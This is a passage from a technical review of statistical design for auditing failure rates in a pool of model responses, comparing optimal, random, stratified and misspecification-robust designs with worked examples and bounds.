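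The allocation can also introduce bias. A group with no failures in the pilot gets no more labels, so its estimate stays at zero. A group with an unusually high pilot rate gets more labels, which pull its estimate back towards the truth. Because this corrects overestimates but not underestimates, the estimated rate is too low on average.

Morikawa and colleagues found that, after small pilots, rules of this kind could be more than ten times worse than the best allocation. Their method draws a plausible spread for each group from a probability distribution that is wide when the group has few labels. It then gives the next label to the group where, given that spread, it would reduce variance most. A group with 20 labels and no failures still gets more labels occasionally, because its true spread might not be zero.

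Morimoto, Goldin and Ho (2025), in *Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning*, instead add a margin for uncertainty to each group's estimated spread and split part of the budget equally among the groups. They also learn the groups from early labels by training a classifier to predict the outcome. This step may not work when failures are rare. If no response has more than a 50% chance of failing, the most accurate classifier predicts that every response will pass, so it doesn't divide them into groups. The researchers suggest penalizing missed failures more heavily when training the classifier.

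### Very rare failures

The usual confidence interval doesn't work when the sample contains no failures, because the estimated rate and its standard error are both zero and the interval is a single point at 0%. With fewer than about 50 labels, Merad and colleagues use the bootstrap, which resamples the labels many times. But resampling a set with no failures produces only sets with no failures, so the bootstrap interval is also a single point at 0%.

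The auditor can still calculate an upper bound. If the true rate is p, a simple random sample of n responses has a chance of about (1 − p)ⁿ of containing no failures. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. With 300 labels and no failures, the bound is 0.99%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no failures. A red team may find such failures sooner, but its attacks are not a random sample of the pool, so its success rate doesn't estimate the failure rate.

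Oversampling risky responses raises the upper bound on the failure rate when the audit finds no failures. If the auditor uses the Neyman allocation of 126, 89 and 85 labels and finds none, all the failures could still be among the low-risk responses, which have the lowest sampling rate. With a failure rate of 2.35% in that group, there would be a 5% chance of finding no failures in its 126 labels. The group is 60% of the pool, so the upper bound for the pool is 1.41%. Proportional allocation keeps the bound at 0.99%, so it is the safer choice for an auditor who expects to find no failures and wants to show that the rate is low.

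## The case for designing against a wrong model

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate without a model. But an auditor who wants to predict the labels of unlabelled items, or to learn how steeply failures rise with the risk score, has to fit a model. Supporters of robust design assume that this model is always wrong to some extent, so they treat it as an approximation and choose items so that its errors have little effect on the results.

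### Variance error and bias error

*A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design* (Box and Draper, 1959) points out that designs chosen only to reduce variance often conflict with an experimenter's intuition. If a straight line were exactly right at every temperature, the best way to study a narrow range would be to measure far outside it, because widely spaced points determine a line most precisely. Few chemists would do this, because they trust the line only over a short range.

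Their remedy was to count two kinds of error. *Variance error* comes from noise in the observations, and *bias error* comes from fitting a curve of the wrong shape. In their simplest case, an experimenter fits a straight line for x between −1 and 1, but the truth is a quadratic, β₀ + β₁x + β₂x². The observations lie symmetrically around zero, and c is the average of x² among them. The mean squared error of the line's predictions, averaged over the range and multiplied by n/σ², is

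[1 + 1/(3c)] + α² [(c − 1/3)² + 4/45]

where α = β₂√n/σ compares the curvature with the sampling error. The first bracket is the variance error, which shrinks as the observations spread out. The rest is the bias error, which is smallest when c is 1/3. The 4/45 is misfit that no straight line can avoid.

The best spread of the observations, √c, depends on the balance between the two errors:

| Balance of errors | α | Best spread |
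|---|---|---|
| Variance only | 0 | As wide as possible |
| Variance four times bias | 1.82 | 0.72 |
| Variance equal to bias | 4.49 | 0.62 |
| Bias only | Infinite | 0.58 |

Evenly spaced observations have a spread of 0.58, and the D-optimal design, with half the observations at each end of the range, has a spread of 1. So when the errors from variance and bias are equal, the best design is close to the one that ignores variance. Box and Draper called this conclusion "somewhat remarkable". They suggested that an experimenter who has to simplify might do better to ignore variance than to ignore bias.

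Bias matters more relative to variance in the example pool. With the risk scores coded as −1, 0 and 1, the failure rate of medium-risk responses is 8.5 percentage points below the midpoint of the low- and high-risk rates, so β₂ is 8.5 points. The average variance of a label in the pool is about 0.028, so σ/√n is about 0.96 points with 300 labels and α is 8.8. If the scores covered the whole range evenly, the best spread would be 0.59. Because α grows with √n, protection against bias becomes more important as the budget increases.

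Box and Draper also considered polynomials of any degree. If the auditor fits a polynomial of degree d₁ and the truth has degree d₂, the bias error is smallest when the averages of x, x², x³ and so on, up to the power d₁ + d₂, are the same among the chosen items as over the whole range. Royall and Herson's balanced samples, described in the previous section, came from a different field but match the same kind of averages, so they also make the chosen items resemble the population.

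The conclusion about ignoring variance depends on what counts as a typical experiment. Box and Draper argued that an experimenter would choose a model whose bias error was no larger than its variance error, and they took equal errors as the typical case. They admitted that this idea was imprecise.

### The worst case over many departures

A true curve need not be a polynomial. In 1975 Peter Huber derived designs for a straight line that minimise the largest error over every departure up to a certain size, and Douglas Wiens later extended them to models with many features. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, writes the average response at x as

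f(x)ᵀθ + ψ(x)

where θ holds the coefficients of the best fit over the whole pool and ψ (psi) is the departure from it. The departure must meet two conditions, with both sums running over the pool:

Σ f(x) ψ(x) = 0  and  Σ ψ(x)² ≤ τ²/n

The first condition follows from the definition of θ, because if ψ contained a slope, a different line would fit better. The second condition limits the total size of the departure.

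The ordinary least squares coefficients have bias M⁻¹b, where b = Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) ψ(xᵢ) and wᵢ is the design's weight on item i. If every item in the pool has the same weight, the first condition makes b, and therefore the bias, zero. With any other weights, some allowed departure may bias the fit.

Wiens adds up the squared prediction errors over the pool and finds the departure that makes the sum largest. The result is

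((σ² + τ²)/n) × [(1 − ν) × variance term + ν × worst squared bias]

where ν = τ²/(σ² + τ²). The variance term is the sum of the scaled prediction variances v(x). The worst squared bias is for a departure whose squares add up to one, and it includes the departure itself, so it can't be less than 1. Setting ν to 0 gives the V-optimal design, and setting it to 1 gives the *uniform* design, which weights all items equally.

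An auditor may find it hard to choose ν. Wiens proves that the same family of designs includes the one with the least variance for a given limit on the worst bias, and the one with the smallest worst bias for a given limit on the variance, so the auditor can set whichever limit is easier to justify. But the limit on the departure shrinks as n grows only to keep bias and variance comparable in the mathematics, and a real pool's misfit stays the same. As the budget grows, τ² therefore has to grow with it, and ν moves towards 1.

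His example of a straight line on 40 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 shows how far apart the two ends are:

| Design | Variance term | Worst squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Half the labels at each end point (V-optimal) | 54 | 20 |
| Equal labels at all 40 points (uniform) | 80 | 1 |

The 20 comes from a departure concentrated on the two end points. If ψ is about 0.71 at both ends and close to zero elsewhere, its squared values add up to one. The fitted line passes through the average labels at the ends, so all 40 predictions are off by about 0.71, and 40 × 0.71² is about 20. The uniform design has only 1/20 of its labels at the ends, and the other points cancel any bias those labels cause.

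By these figures, the uniform design has the smaller worst-case error when ν is above about 0.58. With 300 labels and the noise of the example pool, a typical departure from the model of under 0.2 percentage points is enough to reach that threshold, provided all of it falls in the worst possible places. Huber himself warned that a minimax procedure may guard "only against some very unlikely contingency".

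Other designs compromise between these two extremes. For a straight line on a continuous range, Huber's design spreads the items with a density proportional to x² − a where that is positive, and places none elsewhere. The number a depends on ν. When ν is 0.5, the density is about four times as high at the ends of the range as in the middle. When ν falls below 25/106, or about 0.24, the design leaves out the middle of the range, and as ν approaches 0, all the items move to the two ends.

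### Robust design in the example pool

Wiens's uniform design gives the same weight to every item in the pool, not to every risk score. In the example pool, it is the proportional design, with 180, 90 and 30 labels. Anyone who completely distrusts the line would therefore label the same mix of items as in a proportional random sample.

With three scores and a straight line, departures from the line can only be proportional to 1, −4 and 6 at scores 0, 1 and 2, or to the same numbers with their signs reversed. The actual gaps of 1.1, −4.5 and 6.8 points fit this pattern. The next table shows how each design performs with 300 labels and ordinary least squares. The middle columns are averages over the pool, in squared percentage points, calculated as if every label had the pool's average noise. Bias is measured from the pool's best line.

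| Design | Prediction variance | Squared bias | Pool failure rate from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (uniform over items) | 1.9 | 0 | 3.2% |
| Equal numbers at each score | 1.9 | 3.7 | 2.9% |
| D-optimal | 1.6 | 10.1 | 5.75% |
| V-optimal | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.75% |

The D- and V-optimal designs have no medium-risk labels, so they fit a line through the low- and high-risk rates and put the medium-risk rate at the midpoint, 10.5%, instead of 2%. This nearly doubles the pool's estimated failure rate. The V-optimal design would predict better than the proportional one only if the medium-risk rate were within about 1.8 points of the midpoint, but it is 8.5 points away.

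D-optimality also has robust versions. Pesce and Riccomagno (2018), in *Large Datasets, Bias and Model Oriented Optimal Design of Experiments*, describe how to use Wiens's version to pick items from a large dataset. Like the version for predictions, it gives the ordinary optimal design when ν is 0 and the uniform design when ν is 1. They also describe an older approach that maximises det M while keeping the bias below a set limit. They found Wiens's algorithm demanding because it stores and factorises very large matrices. They judged that the methods they reviewed suit data with many items and few features better than data with many of both.

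### Rounding and noise

Robust designs can be hard to convert into whole numbers of labels. Wiens advises against using Pukelsheim and Rieder's efficient rounding for his designs because it is "too often very unstable" and can greatly increase the worst-case error. His example fits a quadratic curve on the same 40 points with only 14 labels. A likely cause is that a robust design may spread small weights over more points than there are labels, and efficient rounding can't leave any of those points out.

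Wiens instead rounds every number of labels up and then removes labels one at a time, each time choosing the one that least affects the worst-case error. This usually increases that error only slightly. He would use efficient rounding only if the auditor may add labels later and needs to keep all the earlier ones.

Another risk, besides departures from the line, is that labels from the same annotator may be correlated or that label variance may differ between groups. In *A Note on Minimax Robustness of Designs Against Correlated or Heteroscedastic Responses*, Wiens (2024) shows that the best design for independent labels with equal variance is also minimax over a broad class of such patterns. The class includes every pattern whose covariance matrix is below a certain size. The worst case in this class is independent labels that all have the largest allowed variance, and the original design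 is the best one for that case.

This result justifies ignoring correlations that the auditor knows nothing about, but they can still do harm. If every pair of 300 labels had a correlation of 0.05, the class would have to allow a variance about 16 times that of a single label. An auditor who knows that high-risk labels are much noisier than the others can often improve on a design that ignores this.

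Labels can also contain gross errors, such as a severity score of 10 entered as 1. *M-estimation* reduces the influence of such outliers by giving large residuals less weight than least squares does. Hu and Wiens (2026), in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, prove that in large samples the minimax designs for least squares are also minimax for M-estimation, apart from a small change in ν that they recommend ignoring. Their proof assumes symmetric errors, which may be reasonable for severity scores but not for yes/no labels when failures are rare.

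### Why the items should be random

In the 40-point example, the worst squared bias of the two-endpoint design is 20, half the number of points. With 10,000 evenly spaced points it would be 5,000. On a continuous range it has no limit, and the same is true of any design that uses finitely many points. A departure from the model can be arbitrarily large at those points and zero elsewhere, and its average square is still zero because isolated points take up none of the range.

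Wiens (2024), in *Jittering and Clustering*, reviews the dispute over this result, which he first proved in 1992. At the time he thought such spiked departures were too unlikely to guard against, so he approximated the ideal density with a fixed set of points. Some statisticians did not accept this. Waite and Woods later proposed drawing the points at random from small intervals around chosen locations. Because nobody knows the points in advance, a departure can't be concentrated on them.

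Wiens adopted this idea and tested it with ten observations, a straight line and ν = 0.5. Drawing all ten points independently from Huber's density gave an average loss of 2.72, compared with 2.31 for the ideal design, which no finite sample can match exactly. When he drew points from ten short intervals, taking exactly one from each gave smaller and less variable losses than drawing all ten from the intervals at random. Stratified sampling has the same advantage over simple random sampling.

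A pool of responses is finite, so the worst case is finite too, but the argument still applies. A spiked departure may even occur in a real audit. If a developer can work out which prompts the auditor's rule will select, they can fix the model's behavior on only those prompts. Drawing prompts at random from a wide set makes this much harder.

### Weighting changes the best design

Azriel (2021), in *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*, argues that Box and Draper's conclusion comes from how they fitted the line. Ordinary least squares estimates the best line for the mix of items that people labelled. In a large sample, the resulting bias dominates the variance, and only a uniform design avoids it.

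An auditor who draws the items at random can correct for this bias by weighting each label by the inverse of its sampling density (Horvitz–Thompson weighting), as long as the density is positive everywhere. The remaining bias becomes negligible compared with the variance as the sample grows.

The equal design for the example pool has 100 labels at each score. To represent the pool, each low-risk label needs a weight of 1.8, each medium-risk label 0.9 and each high-risk label 0.3. These weights raise the average prediction variance from 2.05 to 2.28 in units of σ²/n, a small increase compared with the squared bias of 3.7 squared points that they remove.

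Once weighting has dealt with the bias, the uniform design is no longer the best. For a pool of N items, let πᵢ be the probability that a single draw selects item i, and let h(x) be f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x), with M the pool's average information matrix. The average squared error of the weighted fit, measured from the pool's best line, is about

(1/(nN²)) Σ h(xᵢ) (σ² + ψ(xᵢ)²)/πᵢ

The departure ψ now adds to the variance instead of causing a bias. The best πᵢ is proportional to √h(xᵢ) if noise is the only concern, and to h(xᵢ) if the worst departure is the only concern. Azriel proves that the minimax design for the sum of the two is proportional to √h where h is low and to h where h is high. For a straight line, it is proportional to h everywhere if the noise variance is no larger than the limit on the average squared departure.

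On the range from −1 to 1, h(x) is 1 + 3x², so the design samples the ends four times as densely as the middle. Its density is almost the same as that of Huber's compromise with ν = 0.5, although Huber's designs were for unweighted least squares.

Azriel tested the designs in simulations with 50 observations. When the truth was quadratic and the noise variance equaled the average squared departure, the scaled error was 4.93 for uniform sampling, 4.31 for the square-root rule and 4.22 for the minimax design. For a quadratic fit to a cubic truth, the figures were 8.77, 6.76 and 6.42. Uniform sampling had the largest error in every case. With more noise, the square-root rule did about as well as the minimax design or slightly better.

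In the example pool, h is 1.56 for low- and medium-risk responses and 6 for high-risk ones. The noise variance is about 24 times the average squared departure, so the square-root rule should be close to the best. It splits 300 labels into 164, 82 and 54, and its average prediction variance is 1.87, compared with 2.00 for the proportional design. The improvement is modest, but the auditor gets it without having to assume the line is correct.

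These results weaken the case for ignoring variance, but they don't remove the need to allow for bias. They hold when the auditor draws items at random, records their selection probabilities and uses the weights in the analysis. The theory is also for large samples. Someone who picks items by a fixed rule and fits an unweighted line still faces the bias from a wrong model that Box and Draper described.

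### Volume sampling for arbitrary labels

All the guarantees so far depend on a limit on the size of the departure from the model or on an assumption about the noise. In *Minimax experimental design*, Dereziński, Clarkson and colleagues (2019) require only that the labels have finite variance, so the labels could come from any process that meets this condition, even one designed to defeat the auditor. They estimate the line that best fits the whole pool, which exists even if the true relationship isn't linear.

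No fixed choice of items can work here, because the labels could be misleading on those items. The solution uses volume sampling, which appeared earlier as a way to round A-optimal designs. In its simplest form, volume sampling draws only as many items as the model has coefficients.

For a straight line, this means drawing two items with a probability proportional to the squared difference between their scores. In the example pool, the possible pairs are:

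| Scores in the pair | Probability | Slope between the true rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 40% | 1 point |
| 1 and 2 | 6.7% | 18 points |
| 0 and 2 | 53.3% | 9.5 points |

The average slope, weighted by these probabilities, is 6.7 points, the same as the slope of the pool's best line. The intercepts also average to the best line's intercept. So a line through just two labels is an unbiased estimate of the best line for all 10,000, even though the true rates are curved. That estimate is very imprecise, and the remaining labels make it more precise.

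The full method has three steps:

1. Draw d items by volume sampling, where d is the number of coefficients.
2. Draw the other n − d items independently, with probabilities qᵢ that mix three rules: equal chances, chances proportional to h(xᵢ), and chances proportional to f(xᵢ)ᵀM⁻²f(xᵢ), the quantity in the A-optimality check.
3. Fit the model by least squares, weighting each draw by 1/qᵢ.

The independent draws account for most of the reduction in error. On their own, however, they occasionally produce a set of items that barely determines the coefficients, and the error can then be so large that the average error cannot be bounded. Including the volume sample controls the error in those rare cases and keeps the estimate unbiased.

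To state the guarantee, let φ (phi) be the trace of (Σ f(xᵢ)f(xᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹, with the sum over the whole pool. If the model were correct, σ²φ would be the sum of the coefficients' variances after people had labelled every item. For any ε > 0, Dereziński and colleagues show that a random design of order

d log N + φ/ε

labels keeps the extra squared error in the coefficients, compared with labelling the whole pool, below ε times the expected sum of squared gaps between all the labels and the best line. For a correct model with independent, equal-variance noise, a known bound for the A-optimal design needs d + φ/ε labels. Dropping the assumptions about the labels therefore costs little more than a logarithmic factor. For predictions instead of coefficients, d replaces φ and the requirement is of order d log N + d/ε.

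The A-optimal design for a particular pool may still do much better than the random design, because the theorem matches a bound that holds for all pools. In the example pool, φ is 3.78/10,000, and the bound for 300 labels gives a sum of variances almost equal to the proportional design's 3.78σ²/n. The A-optimal design reaches 2.62σ²/n if the line is correct.

The constants are also large. The proof multiplies d log N by at least 1,024. With two coefficients and 10,000 items, that is more labels than there are items. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee anything for an audit with 300 labels. Its main value is in showing that, as problems grow, protecting against every possible set of labels need not require labeling many items.

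### Smaller changes to a standard design

Some methods, such as *LowCon*, protect against a wrong model without solving a minimax problem. *LowCon* is a rule for choosing items from a large pool when labels are expensive. To show why it is needed, Meng, Xie and colleagues (2020) used data that follow a line plus a wave. They drew ten items with probabilities based on h(x) and fitted a line without inverse-probability weights. It was far from the line fitted to the full data.

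They assume that the departure at x is at most α times the length of the feature vector, where α is now simply a limit on misfit. The squared error of the coefficients is then at most

σ² trace(M⁻¹) + α² trace(M)/λ_min(M)

where M is the total information matrix of the chosen items and λ_min is its smallest eigenvalue. The second term is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so that the items give the same amount of information about every combination of coefficients. LowCon therefore starts from an *orthogonal Latin hypercube*, a set of points that are evenly spread along each feature and nearly uncorrelated between features. It then picks the items in the pool closest to those points. Meng and colleagues report that it was the only method they compared that was robust to various kinds of misfit.

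The Latin hypercube protects against a bend by spreading the items evenly. The bound does not require this, so it does not explain the success by itself. With risk scores coded as −1, 0 and 1, the D-optimal design also has equal eigenvalues, so it minimises the second term without labelling any medium-risk responses.

Another approach is to add possible extra terms to the model without fully committing to them. In 1994 William DuMouchel and Bradley Jones proposed a Bayesian version of D-optimality with two kinds of terms. *Primary* terms are certainly in the model, while *potential* terms, such as squares and products of features, have coefficients that are probably close to zero. Each potential coefficient has a prior distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The design maximises

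det(M + (σ²/τ²)K)

where M is the total information matrix for all the terms, and K is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each potential term and 0 for each primary one. Draper and Guttman, in *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*, also treat the effects of omitted terms as random, for models of first and second order.

In the example pool, the intercept and slope are primary and x² is a potential term, with the scores again coded as −1, 0 and 1. The coefficient of x² is then the size of the bend, meaning the distance between the medium-risk rate and the midpoint of the other two. The share of labels that go to the medium-risk group is

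(2 − √(1 + 3r))/3, with r = σ²/(nτ²)

as long as r is less than 1. If the auditor expects a bend smaller than about 0.96 points, r is above 1 and the group gets no labels, as under ordinary D-optimality. With an expected bend of 2 points it gets 70 of the 300 labels, and with the true 8.5 points it gets 98, almost the equal design. The auditor only has to guess the rough size of the bend.

This method is especially useful when a model has too many possible squares and products to estimate them all. The prior supplies some information about every potential term, so the determinant is positive even with fewer labels than terms. The design gives little protection if τ is too small or if the list of potential terms leaves out the one that matters. It spreads out the items but doesn't change how the auditor fits the line, so the auditor still has to add the curve to the model, or use weights,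 to avoid bias.

The auditor can also reserve some labels for testing the model. Box and Draper required a design first to keep prediction error small, and second to give a good chance of detecting a poor fit. When a straight line is fitted but the true relationship is quadratic, the second requirement favours a large average of x⁴ among the chosen items. The most extreme such design puts all but two observations in the middle and one far out on each side. Box and Draper rejected it because it would fit badly if the truth also had a cubic term, and recommended a compromise.

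For the example pool, the auditor could start from the D-optimal design and move 30 labels to the medium-risk group, leaving 135 in each of the others. This lowers the D-efficiency only to 95%. The estimated bend would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, so most audits would detect the true bend of 8.5 points. A bend of 3 points would make the V-optimal design predict worse than the proportional one but would usually go undetected, so a passed test is weak evidence that the line is safe to use.

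If the test fails, the auditor needs labels for a better model. Box and Draper also wanted the first set of observations to form the core of a larger design that could fit a more complex curve. In the example, the 30 medium-risk labels already let the auditor estimate a separate rate for each score. Any further labels can go to that group, where they will improve the estimate most.

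## How much error a wrong model causes

People who favor optimal design, random sampling or robust design disagree first about how much error a wrong model causes. We can calculate this error exactly for the failure rate of the example pool.

### The failure rate in the example pool

The D-optimal design skips the medium-risk responses, so the line fitted to its data gives them a failure rate of 10.5%, when the true rate is 2%. For the whole pool, the line gives an estimate of 5.75%, when the true rate is 3.2%.

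This bias of 2.55 percentage points is the line's 8.5-point error for the medium-risk group multiplied by that group's 30% share of the pool. With 300 labels, the standard error is 1.02 points, and a 95% interval contains the true rate only about 29% of the time. A larger budget reduces the standard error but not the bias, so the interval contains the true rate even less often. With 1,200 labels, the standard error is half as large, and the interval contains the true rate in about one in a thousand audits.

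A line fitted to a simple random sample is also wrong at every score, yet it gets the pool's rate almost exactly right. Least squares with an intercept always passes through the average of the labelled items, so the estimated rate for the pool is

ȳ + b(x̄ − x̄ₛ)

where ȳ is the sample's failure rate, b is the fitted slope, and x̄ and x̄ₛ are the mean scores in the pool and the sample. In a random sample, ȳ is correct on average and x̄ₛ is close to x̄, so even a badly wrong slope has little to act on. The remaining bias is about 0.01 points with 300 labels and shrinks as the sample grows. In the D-optimal design x̄ₛ is 1 instead of 0.5, so the wrong slope moves the estimate by nearly 5 points.

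The mix of labelled items causes such a bias only when the model is wrong, as *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) explains for regression in general.

If the line is correct, with true rates of 1%, 10.5% and 20%, the pool's rate is 5.75% and the D-optimal estimate is unbiased. The table compares that estimate with the alternatives in this case, using 300 labels for each and giving results in percentage points.

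| Labels and estimate | Bias if the line is wrong | Standard error if the line is wrong | Standard error if the line is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal, fitted line | 2.55 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Simple random sample, sample rate | 0 | 1.02 | 1.34 |
| Simple random sample, fitted line | −0.01 | 0.98 | 1.29 |
| Neyman allocation, group rates | 0 | 0.82 | 1.11 |

If the line is right, a simple random sample needs about 522 labels to match the D-optimal design with 300. Neyman allocation, which allots labels to each group in proportion to its size times its spread, needs only about 354. It achieves roughly three-quarters of the D-optimal design's reduction in variance relative to simple random sampling without using the line, although the auditor must know or estimate the spreads.

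Trusting the line can therefore add much more error than it removes. It lowers the standard error from 1.11 to 1.02 points when the line is right, but raises the typical error (the root mean squared error) from 0.82 to 2.75 points when the line is as wrong as in the example. With 300 labels, the D-optimal design loses its advantage over Neyman allocation once the medium-risk rate is little more than 1 point below the midpoint of the other two.

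### A bound on the worst prediction

The example has only one feature and a severe bend. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives a limit on the error for any number of features, provided the model is approximately right everywhere. The paper is about a learner that tries actions to find the one with the highest reward. In an audit, the actions are kinds of item and the reward is the failure rate.

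Suppose some choice of coefficients θ predicts the true failure rate μ(x) to within ε for every kind of item:

μ(x) = f(x)ᵀθ + ψ(x), with |ψ(x)| ≤ ε

Suppose also that the auditor observes the true rate, without noise, for each kind of item in the design. If the design gives weight wᵢ to items of kind i, the least-squares coefficients are

θ̂ = M⁻¹ Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) μ(xᵢ) = θ + M⁻¹ Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) ψ(xᵢ)

The linear part comes back exactly, and only the departures ψ at the labelled items disturb it. Their effect on the prediction at any x is

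f(x)ᵀ(θ̂ − θ) = Σ wᵢ ψ(xᵢ) f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(xᵢ)

Because each |ψ(xᵢ)| is at most ε, the size of this sum is at most ε Σ wᵢ |f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(xᵢ)|. The weights add up to one, and an average of absolute values never exceeds the root of the average square. The effect is therefore at most

ε √(Σ wᵢ (f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(xᵢ))²) = ε √(f(x)ᵀM⁻¹MM⁻¹f(x)) = ε √v(x)

where v(x) is the scaled prediction variance. The truth at x may differ from f(x)ᵀθ by another ε, so the total error is at most ε(1 + √v(x)). By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, a D-optimal design keeps v(x) at or below d, the number of coefficients. Every prediction is then within

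ε(1 + √d)

of the truth. So the design that minimises the worst variance also limits the worst bias, even though nobody built it for that purpose.

In the example pool, the line that predicts −3.25%, 6.25% and 15.75% misses each true rate by 4.25 points, and no line has a smaller worst error. With ε = 4.25 and d = 2, the bound is 10.3 points. The line fitted with the D-optimal design has an actual worst error of 8.5 points, for medium-risk responses. The sharper bound, which uses v(x), is also 8.5 points for those responses, because v(1) = 1.

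Any method of fitting the labels from the outer groups could be off by those 8.5 points, not just least squares. Someone who knows only that the outer rates are 1% and 20%, and that some line fits within 4.25 points, can conclude only that the medium-risk rate lies between 2% and 19%. The best guess is the middle of that range, which can still be off by 8.5 points. Labels from the medium-risk group would remove the problem.

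Lattimore and colleagues use a nearly D-optimal design, which increases the √d in the bound to √(2d) but uses at most 4d log log d + 16 kinds of item. For 20 coefficients that is about 100, compared with the limit of 210 they give for an exactly D-optimal design. If the observed rates are off by up to β, the bound becomes ε + (ε + β)√(2d).

Approximation theorists, who study how closely simple functions can match complicated ones, have used the same theorem. In their terms, the largest value of any function in the model is at most √d times its root mean square under the D-optimal weights. *A survey on sampling recovery* (2026) reports that several results in the field required assuming an inequality of this kind, until a colleague pointed out that Kiefer and Wolfowitz had already proved it.

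*Sampling projections in the uniform norm* (Krieg, Pozharska and colleagues, 2024) uses the inequality to show that 2d well-chosen items are enough to keep the worst error to order √d times the best possible. With only d items, the factor can grow in proportion to d. The constant in the 2d-item bound is 60, so the result is more useful for understanding how the error grows with d than for estimating the error in a particular audit.

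According to *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), ordinary least squares can amplify misfit by the density ratio, which is how common an item is where predictions are needed divided by how common it is among the labels. For a group with no labels, that ratio is infinite, so this common way of analysing the problem gives no guarantee. The D-optimal design still has a finite error bound because it places the labelled items where they determine the whole line.

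A finite error can still be too large. With 20 coefficients, the factor 1 + √d is about 5.5, so a misfit of at most 1 point could put a single prediction off by 5.5 points, which is more than the example pool's entire failure rate.

### Why the factor is hard to avoid

Lattimore and colleagues also prove a lower bound, building on an argument by Du and colleagues. With many features, a pool can contain a huge number of items whose feature columns are almost at right angles. Suppose one of these items has a failure rate of δ and all the others have a rate of zero. Coefficients that point along that item's features predict δ for it and almost nothing for the rest, so the model is within ε of the true rate on every item. But an auditor sees only zeros until they label that item, and on average they have to search about half the pool to find it.

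It follows that, for some pools, any method guaranteed to find an item whose failure rate is within δ of the highest needs on average at least

½ exp( (d − 1)/8 × (ε/δ)² )

labels. This holds even if the labels contain no noise and the auditor chooses each item after seeing the previous results. If the features are 768 numbers from a language model, a guarantee of 3ε can require more than 21,000 labels, while for 4ε the formula gives only 200. With 20 coefficients it never exceeds about five labels, so the lower bound matters mainly for models with hundreds of features.

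Krieg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for predicting every item. No general method can reduce the factor to a smaller power of d, even if the number of labelled items grows as any fixed power of d.

The factor disappears when the auditor cares about average error. Lattimore and colleagues note that if the labelled items and the items to predict are random draws from the same population, the expected squared error is of order

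d/n + ε²

under reasonable conditions on the features. The misfit enters as ε², with no d multiplying it. A rare item with an unusual failure rate can ruin the worst prediction but barely affects the average.

Fixed items can also achieve this. Krieg and colleagues prove that 4d fixed items can keep the root-mean-square error within a constant multiple of ε. Half the items represent the pool on average, and the other half control the worst case. The same fit then does well by both measures, though the constant is again large, at 84.

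The next table shows three lines for the example pool, without noise. Errors are in percentage points.

| Line | Worst error | Root-mean-square error over the pool | Pool failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible worst error | 4.25 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| Least squares over the whole pool | 6.8 | 3.4 | 3.2% |
| D-optimal, through the outer groups | 8.5 | 4.7 | 5.75% |

A line fitted to a random sample approaches the least-squares line for the whole pool, which minimizes the average squared error and gives the correct failure rate. The line that minimizes the largest error underestimates the failure rate by more than half. A guarantee about the largest error is therefore of little use to an auditor who wants the failure rate.

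### Averaging over every possible misfit

Kong, Yang and Zhong (2026) prove a theorem in *Subdata Selection for Measurement-Constrained Linear Regression under Model Misspecification* that supports optimal design even when the model is wrong. They ask which items minimize the average prediction error over all possible departures of a given size from the assumed model.

They write the departures as a list ψ with one entry for each of the N items in the pool. As in Wiens's robust designs, no change to the coefficients can absorb any part of ψ. The average of its squared entries is τ². Every list that meets these two conditions is equally likely, which is what it means for the *direction* of the misfit to be uniformly random. The loss is the sum, over the whole pool, of the squared gaps between the labels and the fitted values. Its average over both the noise and the departures is

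(σ² + τ²N/(N − d)) × (N − 2d + Σ f(xᵢ)ᵀM⁻¹f(xᵢ))

where the last sum runs over the pool and M is the total information matrix of the chosen items.

The choice of items affects only that sum, which, apart from the factor σ², is N times the average prediction variance. A design that minimises it is called V-optimal. Kong and colleagues call this criterion A-type because a change of coordinates turns it into the trace of an inverse matrix. The size of the misfit, τ², multiplies every design's loss by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which design is best. An auditor who accepts the theorem's assumptions can therefore use the same V-optimal design whether the model is right or wrong.

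The proof treats noise and misfit separately. Noise contributes σ² times the second bracket. In that bracket, N comes from the noise in the labels themselves, the sum comes from the uncertainty of the fitted line, and −2d arises because the labelled items were also used to fit that line. A departure in a random direction averages zero at each item, and its values at different items are almost unrelated. It therefore acts like extra noise and contributes the same bracket, multiplied by τ²N/(N − d).

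But the bend in the example pool puts all 3,000 medium-risk responses on the same side of the line, whereas under the theorem's assumption two responses with the same risk score would have almost unrelated departures from it. A list of departures for the pool can vary in 9,998 independent directions, and only one of them is a bend in the risk score, so under that assumption the bend accounts on average for about 0.01% of the squared misfit.

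The pool's best line has a root-mean-square misfit of 3.4 points. That misfit is a bend, and it adds 10.1 squared points to the V-optimal design's average prediction error, relative to the best line. A misfit of the same size in a random direction would add only about 0.06 squared points.

The average-case theorem doesn't contradict the √d bound or the worst cases behind robust designs, because those results allow the departures to line up with the labelled items, which is extremely unlikely under the theorem's assumptions. The √d bound also concerns the worst single prediction, while the theorem concerns the total squared error over the pool.

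### Simulations and two real datasets

Kong and colleagues call their method ELOS, for expected loss optimal selection. Finding the best set of items exactly is NP-hard, so ELOS starts with a set chosen by IBOSS, an existing method that approximates a D-optimal design by taking the items with the most extreme values of each feature. ELOS then repeatedly swaps batches of items to reduce the criterion.

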